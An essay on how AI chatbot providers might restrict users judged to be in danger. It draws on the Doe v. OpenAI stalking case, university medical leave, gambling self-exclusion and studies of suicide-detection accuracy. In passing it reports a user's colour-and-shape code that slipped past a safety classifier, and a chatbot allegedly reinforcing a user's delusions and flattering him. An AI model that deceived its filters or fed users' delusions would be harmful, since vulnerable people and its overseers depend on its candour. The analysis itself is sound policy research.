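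On August 28, 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons," and the company deactivated it. The e-mail named that category but no particular conversation. He appealed at once. Later that day OpenAI told him it had carefully reviewed his account, was upholding the ban and would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored the account, apologised and told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access. According to the complaint, a human member of the safety team reversed the ban.

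Edelson PC argues that the ban was right and the reversal a disaster, but another reading is possible. One of the man's conversations had the title "Fetal suffocation calculation," which sounds murderous. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests the title may have referred to his theory that mothers' sleep apnea deprives fetuses of oxygen. If chats like that one triggered the flag, the reviewer may have been correct that he was not planning a massacre. The problem is that the reviewer may have considered only that question. Another title, "Violence list expansion," is harder to explain innocently, though Doe knows of it only from a screenshot the man sent her in late September, after the reversal.

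OpenAI soon received more evidence. The man demanded compensation and sent the company a link to one of his reports on Doe. OpenAI advised him to check that he had logged in to the right account. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he could not read them. OpenAI then restored his paid subscription.

In November Doe reported him to OpenAI by name and asked the company to ban him permanently. A support agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling," and she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks he left threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a message to her family implying that she might be dead. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and ordered him into a mental-health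 facility, but on April 8 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there.

Doe sued the next day. Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a request for an emergency order, asked the court to make OpenAI block the user from all its products, warn Doe if he tried to return, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had by then agreed to suspend him "pending a full review," but Doe's lawyers wanted an order because the company had reversed itself once before. In the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, a lawyer not involved in the case called the link between the chatbot and the harm "very attenuated."

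On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until May 6, when the court was to consider a longer injunction. He also ordered the company to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man was not a party to the case, and the judge did not hear from him, although OpenAI had allowed him to appeal its ban.

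OpenAI objected that the order might violate the man's freedom of speech, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking things up, was also too broad. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, the law professor Eugene Volokh had noted before the hearing that Doe's lawyers did not discuss the man's speech rights. He explained that OpenAI could cut the man off without any constitutional problem, but that a court order to do so is an act of government. Courts can restrict the speech of people they jail or commit, but Volokh doubted that they can do it through an emergency order in somebody else's lawsuit.

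The objection seems sound for anything longer than a few days. The court had strong reasons to act fast because the case mainly concerned danger to Doe, not to the man himself. But three weeks was long enough to notify him and let him or a lawyer respond. The outcome of the May 6 hearing is unclear.

### A procedure for protective restrictions

The man who appealed in August 2025 quickly got an answer and then the opposite answer, but apparently nobody discussed the case with him. A better procedure would put the right questions to someone able to answer them. In an emergency, the provider should act first and have a person review the decision within an hour. Milder limits can wait until a person has approved them. Either way, the restriction should expire unless someone renews it with new reasons, so that the user regains access if the company is busy or forgets. The times in the table are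 a judgement, and a provider with better evidence should change them.

| Restriction | Who decides | When it ends unless renewed | Where the user can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | Software may start it; a trained reviewer takes over within an hour | After one hour if nobody has reviewed it, otherwise after 24 hours | To the reviewer, who answers during the pause |
| Night-time limit or loss of a feature | A trained reviewer, in advance | After three days | To a second reviewer, within a day |
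| Suspension of up to a week | A trained reviewer; a qualified person offers to talk to the user within three days | After one week | To a second reviewer within a day, then to an outside body |
| Longer suspension | A clinician from outside the company, who has offered to talk to the user | After 30 days | To an outside body, within a week |

The notice should state in plain words what the provider has limited and until when, what it saw that worried it, what harm it fears, and how the user can reply. The man in *Doe* could answer almost nothing in the reason he was given, "Mass Casualty Weapons". The provider should send the notice by e-mail as well as showing it in the app, and include where to get help. Companies often keep their reasons vague so that fraudsters cannot learn to evade detection, but that justification is weak when the user is not an adversary and the provider wants him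 to change his behavior in response, for example by sleeping more.

The user should be able to answer in his own words or through a friend, and the provider should not hold silence or anger against him. If he refuses to talk to the clinician, the clinician can decide on the available evidence, but that evidence must still meet the standard of proof for a long suspension. The reviewer needs the power to lift the restriction, and should consider whether the first decision was right and whether the user needs protection now. Companies may also have difficulty finding enough trained reviewers.

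Relatives also need somewhere to send information. The provider can read a letter from a worried sister without telling her anything in return. It should treat her account with some caution, since families quarrel, but it helps no one to acknowledge the letter and then go silent, which is what Doe says happened to her.

An outside body should hear appeals against suspensions, because the provider has a stake in the outcome. Providers could fund it jointly, with fees that do not depend on who wins. Its decisions should bind the provider, unlike those of the European dispute bodies. It should review every suspension that lasts longer than 30 days, even if the user has not appealed. A serious drawback is the loss of privacy, because another stranger may have to read very intimate conversations. The user should therefore be able to choose a review based only on the provider's written reasons.

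Users should be able to download their chats and files throughout a suspension. They may need these records for work, and they will need them to contest the decision. The provider could leave out the few passages that are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for suicide.

A provider could avoid this procedure by calling a protective restriction something else, for instance by treating a suicidal user as a rule-breaker. The procedure should therefore apply whenever the provider's main reason is the user's own safety, whatever the provider calls the restriction in its e-mail. An auditor could check the reason by reading a sample of the provider's internal notes.

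### The procedure in the two cases

If the woman in Case A mentions a plan and the provider pauses her chat, an ordinary appeal would come too late to matter, so a person needs to reach her quickly. The notice should tell her that she has done nothing wrong, that the pause will end within a day, and that someone will contact her within the hour. The reviewer should read her statements, as the PAUSE Act would require, but should also ask what she meant and what she needs, and restore the chat early if she is safer with it than without it. She should also be able to correct the record afterwards. If she was quoting a poem, for example, the provider should delete the flag so that it does not count towards a later pause.

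The man in Case B has more time and will probably use it to argue. Before the night-time limit begins, the provider should tell him that he has chatted through most of the past week and has written about spending his savings, and that it will switch off chats from midnight to seven for three days. He might reply that he sleeps in the afternoon, or that the money is a small part of what he has. A second reviewer should take either answer seriously and ask a follow-up question. If he sends twenty appeals in a night, the reviewer can answer them together. The man can appeal again each time the provider renews the limit.

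The man in Case B will also want to argue about his theory. The reviewer should decline, because the limit depends on his sleep and his losses, not on whether he is right about physics. If the provider finds that it misjudged him, its apology should say exactly what it got wrong, for instance that he had been sleeping after all, and should not mention his discovery. Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI's message to her former boyfriend strengthened his belief that he and ChatGPT were right and everyone else was wrong.

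## How universities and gambling companies exclude people for their own good

American universities sometimes send suicidal students home, and gambling companies refuse bets from customers who are ruining themselves. Neither normally asks a judge first. Both resemble a chatbot provider more than a psychiatric hospital does, because they can withdraw a service but cannot lock anyone up or make them accept treatment.

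In February of her first year at Stanford, Lark Trumbly took pills with alcohol and passed out on a dormitory bathroom floor. *The ADA Integration Mandate and Suicidal Students* (Xu, 2022) describes what happened next, based on an interview with her. While she was in hospital on a 72-hour hold, a dean told her that she could not come back "for reasons of liability." She refused to sign a voluntary leave agreement. Less than a day after leaving hospital, she argued her case alone before three administrators, and Stanford sent her home. By her account, nobody suggested a lighter course load or off-campus housing, asked for her psychiatric records, or arranged an independent evaluation.

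At home she was bored and isolated, and she attempted suicide again. She returned the next year, was sexually assaulted, and began cutting herself. When administrators proposed a second leave, she gave in, and this time she recovered. She graduated in 2017. She thinks she might have got better without the second leave, but she thinks universities should be able to compel leave in extreme cases.

### Danger to others and danger to oneself

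The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) forbids discrimination because of a disability, which can include depression. An organisation may still exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to health or safety that reasonable changes to its rules or services cannot remove. For public bodies, including state universities, eCFR's *§ 35.139 Direct threat* (2010) covers only threats to "the health or safety of others." The rule for private businesses and private universities, reproduced by the disability-law resource ILRU, has the same limit. Both rules require an individual assessment of how serious the risk is, how long it will last, how likely the harm is and whether an adjustment would reduce it. Read literally, neither rule lets a university exclude a student who endangers only herself.

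Employers have more freedom to exclude people for their own good. Mario Echazabal had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery since 1972. Chevron twice offered him a job and twice withdrew the offer after a medical examination found liver damage. Its doctors said chemicals at the refinery would make the damage worse. After the second examination, Chevron asked the contractor employing him to move him away from the chemicals or remove him from the refinery, and the contractor laid him off. Two medical witnesses disputed the doctors' opinion, and Echazabal was willing to take the risk.

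In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal regulation that lets employers turn away a disabled worker if the job would endanger his own health. The text of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers only danger to others in the workplace, but the Court thought Congress had left the question open. It said an employer who knowingly hired someone into a job that would injure him would be "asking for trouble" under workplace-safety law. Echazabal, the worker, argued that Congress had meant to end such paternalism. The Court replied that Congress was targeting employers who relied on stereotypes while claiming to protect disabled people, and that the regulation prevented this by requiring employers to assess the particular worker using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence.

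Xu doubts that universities can rely on this ruling, because the Court was deferring to an agency that had expressly included danger to oneself in its rules, and the rules for universities leave it out. Xu found no court decision on whether a private university may force a suicidal student to take leave, but concluded that such policies break the law except in the most severe cases.

A university could argue instead that keeping the student would fundamentally alter what it offers. In response, Xu cites a golf case in which the Supreme Court held that letting a disabled player ride instead of walk did not fundamentally alter the game. Letting a student see a psychiatrist between classes does not turn a university into a psychiatric hospital either, though providing constant supervision might. Commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, suggests that universities can probably rely on separate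 provisions about legitimate safety risks.

In practice, federal officials have tolerated involuntary leave. *Helping Students at Risk of Self-Harm* (McDonough, 2019) reports principles that an Education Department official drew from the department's past cases. Under these principles, a university should first consider adjustments that would let the student stay, then encourage a voluntary withdrawal, and remove the student only as a last resort. It should give notice, listen to the student and take the views of the student's own clinicians seriously. It should not set a fixed minimum length for certain kinds of leave or impose the same conditions for return on everyone.

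Universities also risk being sued for doing too little. In a 2018 case against the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Massachusetts's highest court held that a university may have to take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated plans or intentions to do so. Suicidal thoughts alone do not create the duty. The court's examples of reasonable steps were starting a suicide-prevention protocol, telling the student's emergency contact and calling emergency personnel, none of which involves sending the student away. If a similar duty applied to chatbot providers, the woman in Case A might not trigger it, since she has said she wants to die but has mentioned no plan.

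### The Stanford and Yale settlements

Nine students eventually joined a 2018 lawsuit over Stanford's leave policy. They claimed the university removed students after a psychiatric hospitalisation without properly considering their circumstances. One student was told his illness had affected his friends, but the dean later admitted she had not spoken to them. Another had to leave even though she had told the university her family was abusive. Stanford admitted no fault, but in its *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) it adopted a new policy, agreed to report to the students' lawyers for two years on how the policy was used, and paid $495,000 towards the students' legal costs.

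Two students and the group Elis for Rachael sued Yale in November 2022. The group's alumni, students and relatives had come together after a first-year student, Rachael Shaw-Rosenbaum, died by suicide in 2021. According to CNN, the plaintiffs alleged that officials pressed students into "voluntary" leaves by suggesting that they would otherwise be withdrawn involuntarily. Yale settled without admitting wrongdoing. The *Joint Motion for Approval of Individual Settlement and for Continuing Jurisdiction* (2023) contains the policy it agreed to.

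Both universities can still remove students who endanger only themselves, if there is a significant risk to the student's health or safety that no reasonable accommodation can adequately reduce. Their procedures otherwise differ.

| | Stanford | Yale |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessment | The Dean of Students decides, giving "significant weight" to the student's own clinicians | A head of the health service assesses the student and must "strongly consider" the student's own clinician; a dean decides |
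| Accommodation first | The dean must consult the disability office before deciding | The dean must consider adjustments; part-time study is now available to some students with urgent medical needs |
| Notice | Written reasons before the decision and a chance to reply; a neutral member of staff explains the process | Written reasons with the decision; the student may bring an adviser |
| Appeal | To a more senior official within a week | To the Dean of Yale College within seven days |
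| During the leave | No access to campus without permission; usually keeps e-mail | May visit campus and work there, but must move out; usually keeps e-mail and remote library access for three years |
| Return | Usually after at least one quarter or the period set, once the student meets the conditions | The student may apply when ready, for the start of a term, with a statement and a clinician's letter |

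Both universities must give written reasons to any student they refuse to readmit, and the student can appeal. Yale also dropped a requirement that students stay "constructively occupied" while away, according to the Bazelon Center's *Elis for Rachael v. Yale University Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* (2023), which summarises the deal from the plaintiffs' side. Yale agreed to publish how many students take medical leave and how many requests to return it grants.

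The changes are substantial, but they leave some of the old problems. Stanford's usual minimum of one quarter is in tension with the Education Department's objection to fixed periods. Yale may remove a student for refusing to cooperate with the assessment, whereas Stanford goes ahead with the information it has, which seems fairer to someone who is frightened or ill. Yale also expects returning students to show that they can look after themselves, which is close to the demand that Feinberg disliked. Every appeal goes to an official of the university that made the decision.

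Both settlements handle consent under pressure well. A Stanford student who signs up for voluntary leave has two business days to change their mind, and a Yale student has three days from approval. A chatbot provider that tells a user to accept a time limit or lose the account is in a similar position to the dean at Trumbly's bedside. It should treat a limit accepted on those terms as imposed and give the user the same right to appeal as for any other imposed limit.

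### Whether the threat of removal keeps students silent

Some students will presumably say nothing about being suicidal if they expect the university to send them home for admitting it. Karen Bower, a lawyer for students with disabilities, said in Newsweek's *Dan* (2014) that involuntary-leave policies discourage students from asking for help and make campuses less safe. A student with bipolar disorder expressed the same fear in The Harvard Crimson's *Students' Complaints About Mental Health Services May Mean Fewer Calls for Help* (2012), although Harvard's health service said it had no power to require leave. A founder of Elis for Rachael said in The New York Times' *At Yale a Surge of Activism Forced Changes in Mental Health Policies* (2023) that generations of Yale students had "kept quiet about it for decades."

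These people were campaigning or complaining, so their accounts are not a representative sample, but research supports part of what they say. In a survey of young people, *Non-disclosing youth*, 133 respondents (25.9%) said one reason they hid suicidal thoughts from a mental-health professional was that the professional might not keep them confidential. In interviews for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, young adults said they feared that a professional would report them or have them hospitalised. One, who was seeing a university counsellor, held back because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her." Medical students interviewed for *Understanding Medical Students’ Decision Making in Relation to Seeking Help* trusted the health service more than their university to keep information confidential.

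None of these studies compared universities that remove students with universities that don't, so nobody can say how many students a leave policy discourages from speaking up. But the student with the counsellor was put off by not knowing the rules, and an AI provider can easily fix that by telling users in advance what will happen if they mention suicide, who will read it and how long any pause in access will last. If an accurate description of the policy would scare users out of mentioning suicide, the provider should probably change the policy.

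### Whether disability law reaches chatbots

The ADA probably does not protect a suspended chatbot user. The part that covers private businesses applies to a "place of public accommodation", and courts disagree about whether a business without physical premises can be one. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts let deaf viewers sue Netflix over missing captions on its streaming service. The federal appeals court that covers California, where several of the largest chatbot companies are based, ruled the other way in 2015 in similar cases against Netflix and eBay. It allowed a blind customer's suit against Domino's Pizza in 2019, but only because the website and app were connected to physical restaurants.

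State law may help excluded users more. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate intentionally because of disability, and the state's highest court held in 2019 that people excluded by an online company's terms can sue under it. A provider that closed accounts because users mentioned having bipolar disorder would run a real legal risk, but it would have a better defence if it acted on several sleepless nights and ruinous spending, whatever the diagnosis.

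If the ADA did apply, the provider would face the same problem as universities, because the direct-threat rule for private businesses covers only danger to others. The provider would probably need to show an actual safety risk, based on evidence about the particular user. Soft paternalism already requires something similar.

### Gamblers who ask to be shut out

Gambling companies mostly exclude people who have asked to be excluded. Under self-exclusion, a gambler tells a company to refuse his bets for a fixed time, and he cannot cancel the arrangement early. The minimum period in Britain is six months.

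Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill in 2006 to stop him betting by telephone for six months. An employee agreed, but the company failed to put the block in place. Calvert was soon betting again, and he lost about £2 million in a few months, including £347,000 on a single golf bet. In *Calvert v. William Hill* (2008), the High Court held that a bookmaker has no general duty to protect problem gamblers from their own gambling. However, William Hill had taken on a duty to exclude Calvert with reasonable care when it agreed to his request, and it had breached that duty. He still recovered nothing, because the judge found that he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers, though more slowly. The Court of Appeal upheld the result.

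This reasoning has the uncomfortable consequence that a gambling company has less to fear from breaking its promise when people can easily gamble elsewhere. A chatbot provider whose night-time limit failed could likewise argue that the user would have opened a rival product. That defence would be weaker, because bets with different bookmakers are much alike, but a rival chatbot might not have flattered the user or remembered his theory.

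Regulators have done more than private lawsuits to make exclusion work. In 2023 William Hill's group of companies agreed to pay £19.2 million after the British regulator found failures that included letting 331 customers gamble with one part of the group after they had excluded themselves from another.

National registers let people block themselves from many gambling companies at once. Since 2020, every licensed online gambling company in Britain has had to use a register called GAMSTOP. A person signs up once, for six months, a year or five years, and every company on the register must refuse their bets. When the period ends, the block stays in place until the person asks to lift it and then waits another day. Sweden opened a register called Spelpaus in 2019, and Australia opened BetStop in 2023.

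### How well exclusion works

Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) surveyed 220 people who had excluded themselves from a casino in Quebec. Among those who had done so before, 30% had stopped gambling entirely during the earlier exclusion, but 36% had gone back to the casino and about half had gambled on something else. This group probably did worse than average, since they had needed to exclude themselves again.

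Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people who had joined Missouri's programme between four and ten years earlier. Most had cut down or quit, even though half of those who later tried to enter a Missouri casino got in. The researchers concluded that the decision to enrol probably helped more than the enforcement did. But people who sign up have already decided to change, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have cut down anyway.

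A national register reduces evasion but does not end it. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed 997 Swedes who had gambled online in the past year. About 16% had used Spelpaus, Sweden's national self-exclusion register, and 38% of those had gambled during their exclusion, most often at online casinos. The register binds only companies with a Swedish licence, so people who have excluded themselves can still gamble on foreign sites without one.

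If much of the benefit comes from deciding to enrol, an exclusion that somebody else imposes may achieve less. The Missouri result therefore supports limits that users set for themselves, but offers little support for a provider shutting out a user who is certain he is well.

### Limits that companies impose

Some gambling companies must also restrict customers who have not asked to be excluded. Swiss casinos must bar anyone they know or should suspect is over-indebted or betting more than they can afford. The person can have the bar lifted once the reason for it no longer applies, and an approved specialist takes part in that decision. In Singapore, relatives can apply to have a gambler barred from the casinos, and a committee hears the case. British online gambling companies must act automatically on strong signs of harm, but a person must then review each case and the customer must be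 able to contest the decision.

There is less evidence on imposed limits than on self-exclusion. Broda and colleagues (2008) followed about 47,000 sports bettors at the online company bwin, which let nobody deposit more than €1,000 a day or €5,000 in 30 days. Over two years, only 0.3% tried to exceed those limits. Limits that high cannot have protected many of the people who were losing more than they could afford, because people can afford such different amounts. A single daily cap on chatbot use would have the same problem, since six hours might be harmless for one user and far too much for another who has stopped sleeping.

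Inviting people to choose their own limit is not enough either. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly assigned 4,328 new online slot players in Finland to get a prompt to set a deposit limit, at one of several moments, or no prompt. More of the prompted players set limits, but the groups lost about the same amount of money.

A trial in Norway reduced gamblers' expected losses without restricting anyone. Jonsson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,003 of the state gambling company's biggest spenders to a telephone call about their spending, a letter with similar information, or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses, calculated from how much customers staked, fell by 29% in the telephone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the no-contact group. Most of the difference remained a year later. The company's records did not cover betting elsewhere, so some customers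 may have moved their bets to other companies. Even so, a call from a person does less harm than a wrongful suspension, and the result is a good reason for a provider to try a call first.

### What a chatbot provider can borrow

The man in Case B resembles a gambler in some ways. He stays up all night, spends money he may need, and expects a huge reward to justify it. A night-time limit with a known end date suits that problem fairly well, and a phone call beforehand would suit it better.

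The woman in Case A is more like Lark Trumbly than a gambler. A student removed from her university can lose her home, her friends and her counsellor in the same week, whereas a gambler shut out of a casino seldom loses the only place where he can talk about his troubles, and the casino was not helping him stay alive. Studies of gamblers therefore cannot show how much a suspension would harm the woman. Yale reduced the harm by letting students on leave keep much of their connection to the university, and a provider can do the same by limiting one feature instead of the whole account.

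Universities can also ask the student's own psychiatrist, who may have known her for years. A provider should try to imitate this advantage by letting users who challenge a restriction send in a clinician's letter, and the reviewer should give it real weight. Yale requires such a letter before a student can return, but a provider should not require one, because many users have no clinician and some cannot afford to see one.

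An industry-wide register is the hardest of these ideas to apply to AI. Gambling companies in Britain have to verify who their customers are, but most chatbot providers do not, so a register would require checking every user's identity. Anyone with a suitable computer could also still run an open model at home, which a register would not prevent.

People put themselves on GAMSTOP. If AI companies could add users to a shared list, the larger danger is that they would be sharing a record of who had seemed suicidal or manic. One company's mistake would also affect the user's access to all the others, and fear of being listed could keep the people who most need to talk from doing so. A voluntary register avoids most of these problems. Someone with bipolar disorder could sign up while well and ask every participating provider to block access between midnight and 7 a.m., without telling any of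 them why.

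## Can a provider tell who is in danger?

A user who signs up for a night-time block has told the provider what to protect her from. Most users in danger will never sign up for one, so the provider has to pick out their conversations from hundreds of millions of ordinary ones.

To tell who is in danger, a provider has to detect that a user has said she wants to die and judge whether she means it. If it wants to prevent a suicide by suspending her, it also has to predict whether she would otherwise attempt one. Software detects explicit statements fairly well, but nobody predicts suicide well. It is easy to mistake success at detecting statements for success at predicting suicide.

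### Predicting an act

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years, with 3,428 estimates of how well a given characteristic predicted suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In a plain-language summary, Franklin and Ribeiro write that characteristics such as hopelessness, psychosis and earlier self-injury predict these thoughts or behaviour only slightly better than random guessing.

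Researchers then hoped that computers could combine many weak signs into a strong one. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of such algorithms, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. In the studies that followed people over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide (their sensitivity) and classed the rest as low-risk. They correctly cleared 95% of those who did not die by suicide (their specificity). Only about 6% of the people they flagged died by suicide (their positive predictive value).

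The algorithms did no better than the risk questionnaires hospitals have used for decades, which many clinical guidelines already recommend against relying on. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so even these figures may overstate the algorithms' accuracy.

The positive predictive value is low mainly because suicide is rare. A flag multiplies the odds that someone will die by a fixed amount, called the likelihood ratio:

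likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A flag from these algorithms multiplied the odds of suicide by at most about 10. About 2% of people who leave hospital after harming themselves die by suicide within a year, which is odds of 2 to 98. A tenfold increase would raise those odds to 20 to 98, a probability of about 17%. In the general population, the yearly rate is about 0.01%, and the same flag would raise it to only 0.1%, so 999 of every 1,000 flagged people would not die by suicide that year. Most chatbot users are more like the general population than like recently discharged patients.

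A company could make such a tool sound much better by quoting another statistic, the area under the curve. This is the chance that the tool ranks a random person who came to harm above a random person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) pooled 12 studies with 33,366 participants and found an area of 0.83 for one common type of model. However, in a similar review, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, models with an area of 0.79 caught only 51% of the young people who injured themselves.

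Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should stop sorting patients by predicted risk and offer a needs assessment and proper aftercare to everyone who comes in after self-harm. An AI provider could similarly offer help to every user who mentions suicide.

### Noticing what someone has said

Filters that scan messages for signs of a crisis can score very well in tests. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested one made by Verily, the health company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, psychosis or abuse, the filter flagged 99.0% of the crisis messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the others. But about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. On 794 messages about mental health from another company's collection, the filter correctly passed 85.9%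 of the harmless ones and gave a false alarm for about one in seven. False alarms would presumably be less common for messages on unrelated topics, such as recipes.

OpenAI's general moderation tool missed 58% of the crises in Verily's own set but raised almost no false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's tool, which does not cover every kind of crisis Verily included.

Real conversations are a better test. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model had flagged all six, along with five others. With so few cases, though, the model might catch as few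 as 54% of such conversations in general. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, and Ash's separate safety classifier missed messages written only in the code.

Distress that emerges gradually is much easier to miss. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental-health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asked for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and mentioned five worrying details along the way. The researchers either put all five in one message or spread them over 21 turns, and the support workers decided what a good response would be.

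Four of the six models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded well enough in 26% to 59% of conversations when the details appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 responded well enough in 68% to 97% of conversations when the details appeared together and 59% to 87% when they were scattered. Even the best model fell short in 13% of conversations with scattered details.

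GPT-5.5 can recognise distress. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), it recognised the danger immediately when a simulated teenage girl began by typing that she was tired of everything. Peart and colleagues scored the chatbots' replies, so a model may sometimes have detected a problem without addressing it. A separate monitor that reads the whole conversation might catch more. But the signs from the man in Case B would be scattered in the same way, with a remark about sleep one night and a large purchase the next.

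### Judging whether she means it

A sentence about wanting to die may be a confession, a song lyric or a line of dialogue. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses a classifier that flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide. When it flags either, a banner tells the user where to find human support. A novelist can ignore the banner, but if the same flag paused her account, she would lose an afternoon's work.

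Software also misses possible signs of danger. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a test in which a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, though not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis information.

Trained people agree quite well about what a conversation contains. In the Ash audit, clinicians gave the same verdict in 332 of 343 cases. They agree less about how to respond. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), experts who rated its models' replies to users in distress agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Neither figure measures how well a reader can judge from a transcript whether a user is sincere.

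Clinicians can ask a person about their risk instead of guessing from a transcript. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes the Columbia scale, which gives clinicians a common way to grade how severe a person's suicidal state is. Crisis-line staff and trained volunteers ask directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. The answers can go out of date quickly, since people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation.

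A chatbot is already talking to the user, so it can ask her the same questions. The provider will usually learn more from a direct answer than from rereading her old messages. She may lie if she expects to lose her account for answering honestly, which is another reason for the provider to keep its first response mild.

### Nine million flags a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap somewhat. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the first group was about 1.2 million people. Axios, quoting the newsletter Platformer, put the second at 560,000. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

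ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new estimates of how many were in distress. By September the company claimed over a billion, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the shares have stayed the same, the two groups now number about 1.5 million and 700,000.

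Suppose OpenAI had a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and used it to look for the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent in October 2025. It would find 1.08 million of them, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8 million people. Only 12% of the roughly 9.1 million flags would be correct. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the reviews would take about 756,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for some 19,000 people.

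Better sensitivity would hardly help. Even if a detector missed nobody in danger, only 13% of its flags would be correct, because there are so many users who are not in danger and could be flagged by mistake. Better specificity or a second check would help far more. The table assumes one flag per person per week and a second check that keeps 90% of the correct flags.

| Method | Flags for people to review each week | Correct flags | People in the group missed | Full-time reviewers |
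|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% specificity | 9.1 million | 12% | 120,000 | 19,000 |
| One check, 99.9% specificity | 1.9 million | 57% | 120,000 | 3,900 |
| First check, then software that clears 95% of false alarms | 1.4 million | 71% | 228,000 | 2,900 |
| First check, then software that clears only 50% of false alarms | 5.0 million | 20% | 228,000 | 10,300 |

The last row shows what happens if the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Two programs that both take song lyrics literally are not much better than one. A person who can ask the user a question is a more independent check, but if people did all the second checks, the company would again need 19,000 reviewers.

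OpenAI's method may already wrongly flag a smaller share of users than the detector in the example. Without correction, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users who were not suicidal would have put the share of suicidal users above 1%. To reach its estimate of 0.15%, OpenAI must have used a more precise method or corrected for the errors. It did not publish error rates with its estimates, but it compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

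The Ash audit gives an example of a second check. In September 2025, the researchers ran the judge four times on each of 10,000 conversations and flagged a conversation if any run did. Clinicians found a real concern in 45 (16%) of the 276 flagged conversations that the safety classifier had not already caught. In December, the researchers required at least three of the four runs to agree. Clinicians then reviewed 68 conversations from another 10,000 and found a real concern in 35 (51%).

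Detection was also easier on Ash than it would be on ChatGPT, because about 1% of Ash's conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the random sample of 600, six of the judge's eleven flags were correct, or 55%. With the same error rates but a prevalence of 0.15%, about 15% of flags would be correct.

Even with the 71% in the table, the company would wrongly restrict about 400,000 people every week if it restricted everyone who passed both checks.

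### Alerts that never came

A company can avoid false alarms by acting only on very strong signs, but then it misses some people in danger. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts in certain high-risk situations. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children, tested these alerts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

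Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked ChatGPT accounts, and no parent received an alert. The full test of 450 prompts produced two alerts, which came only for accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts.

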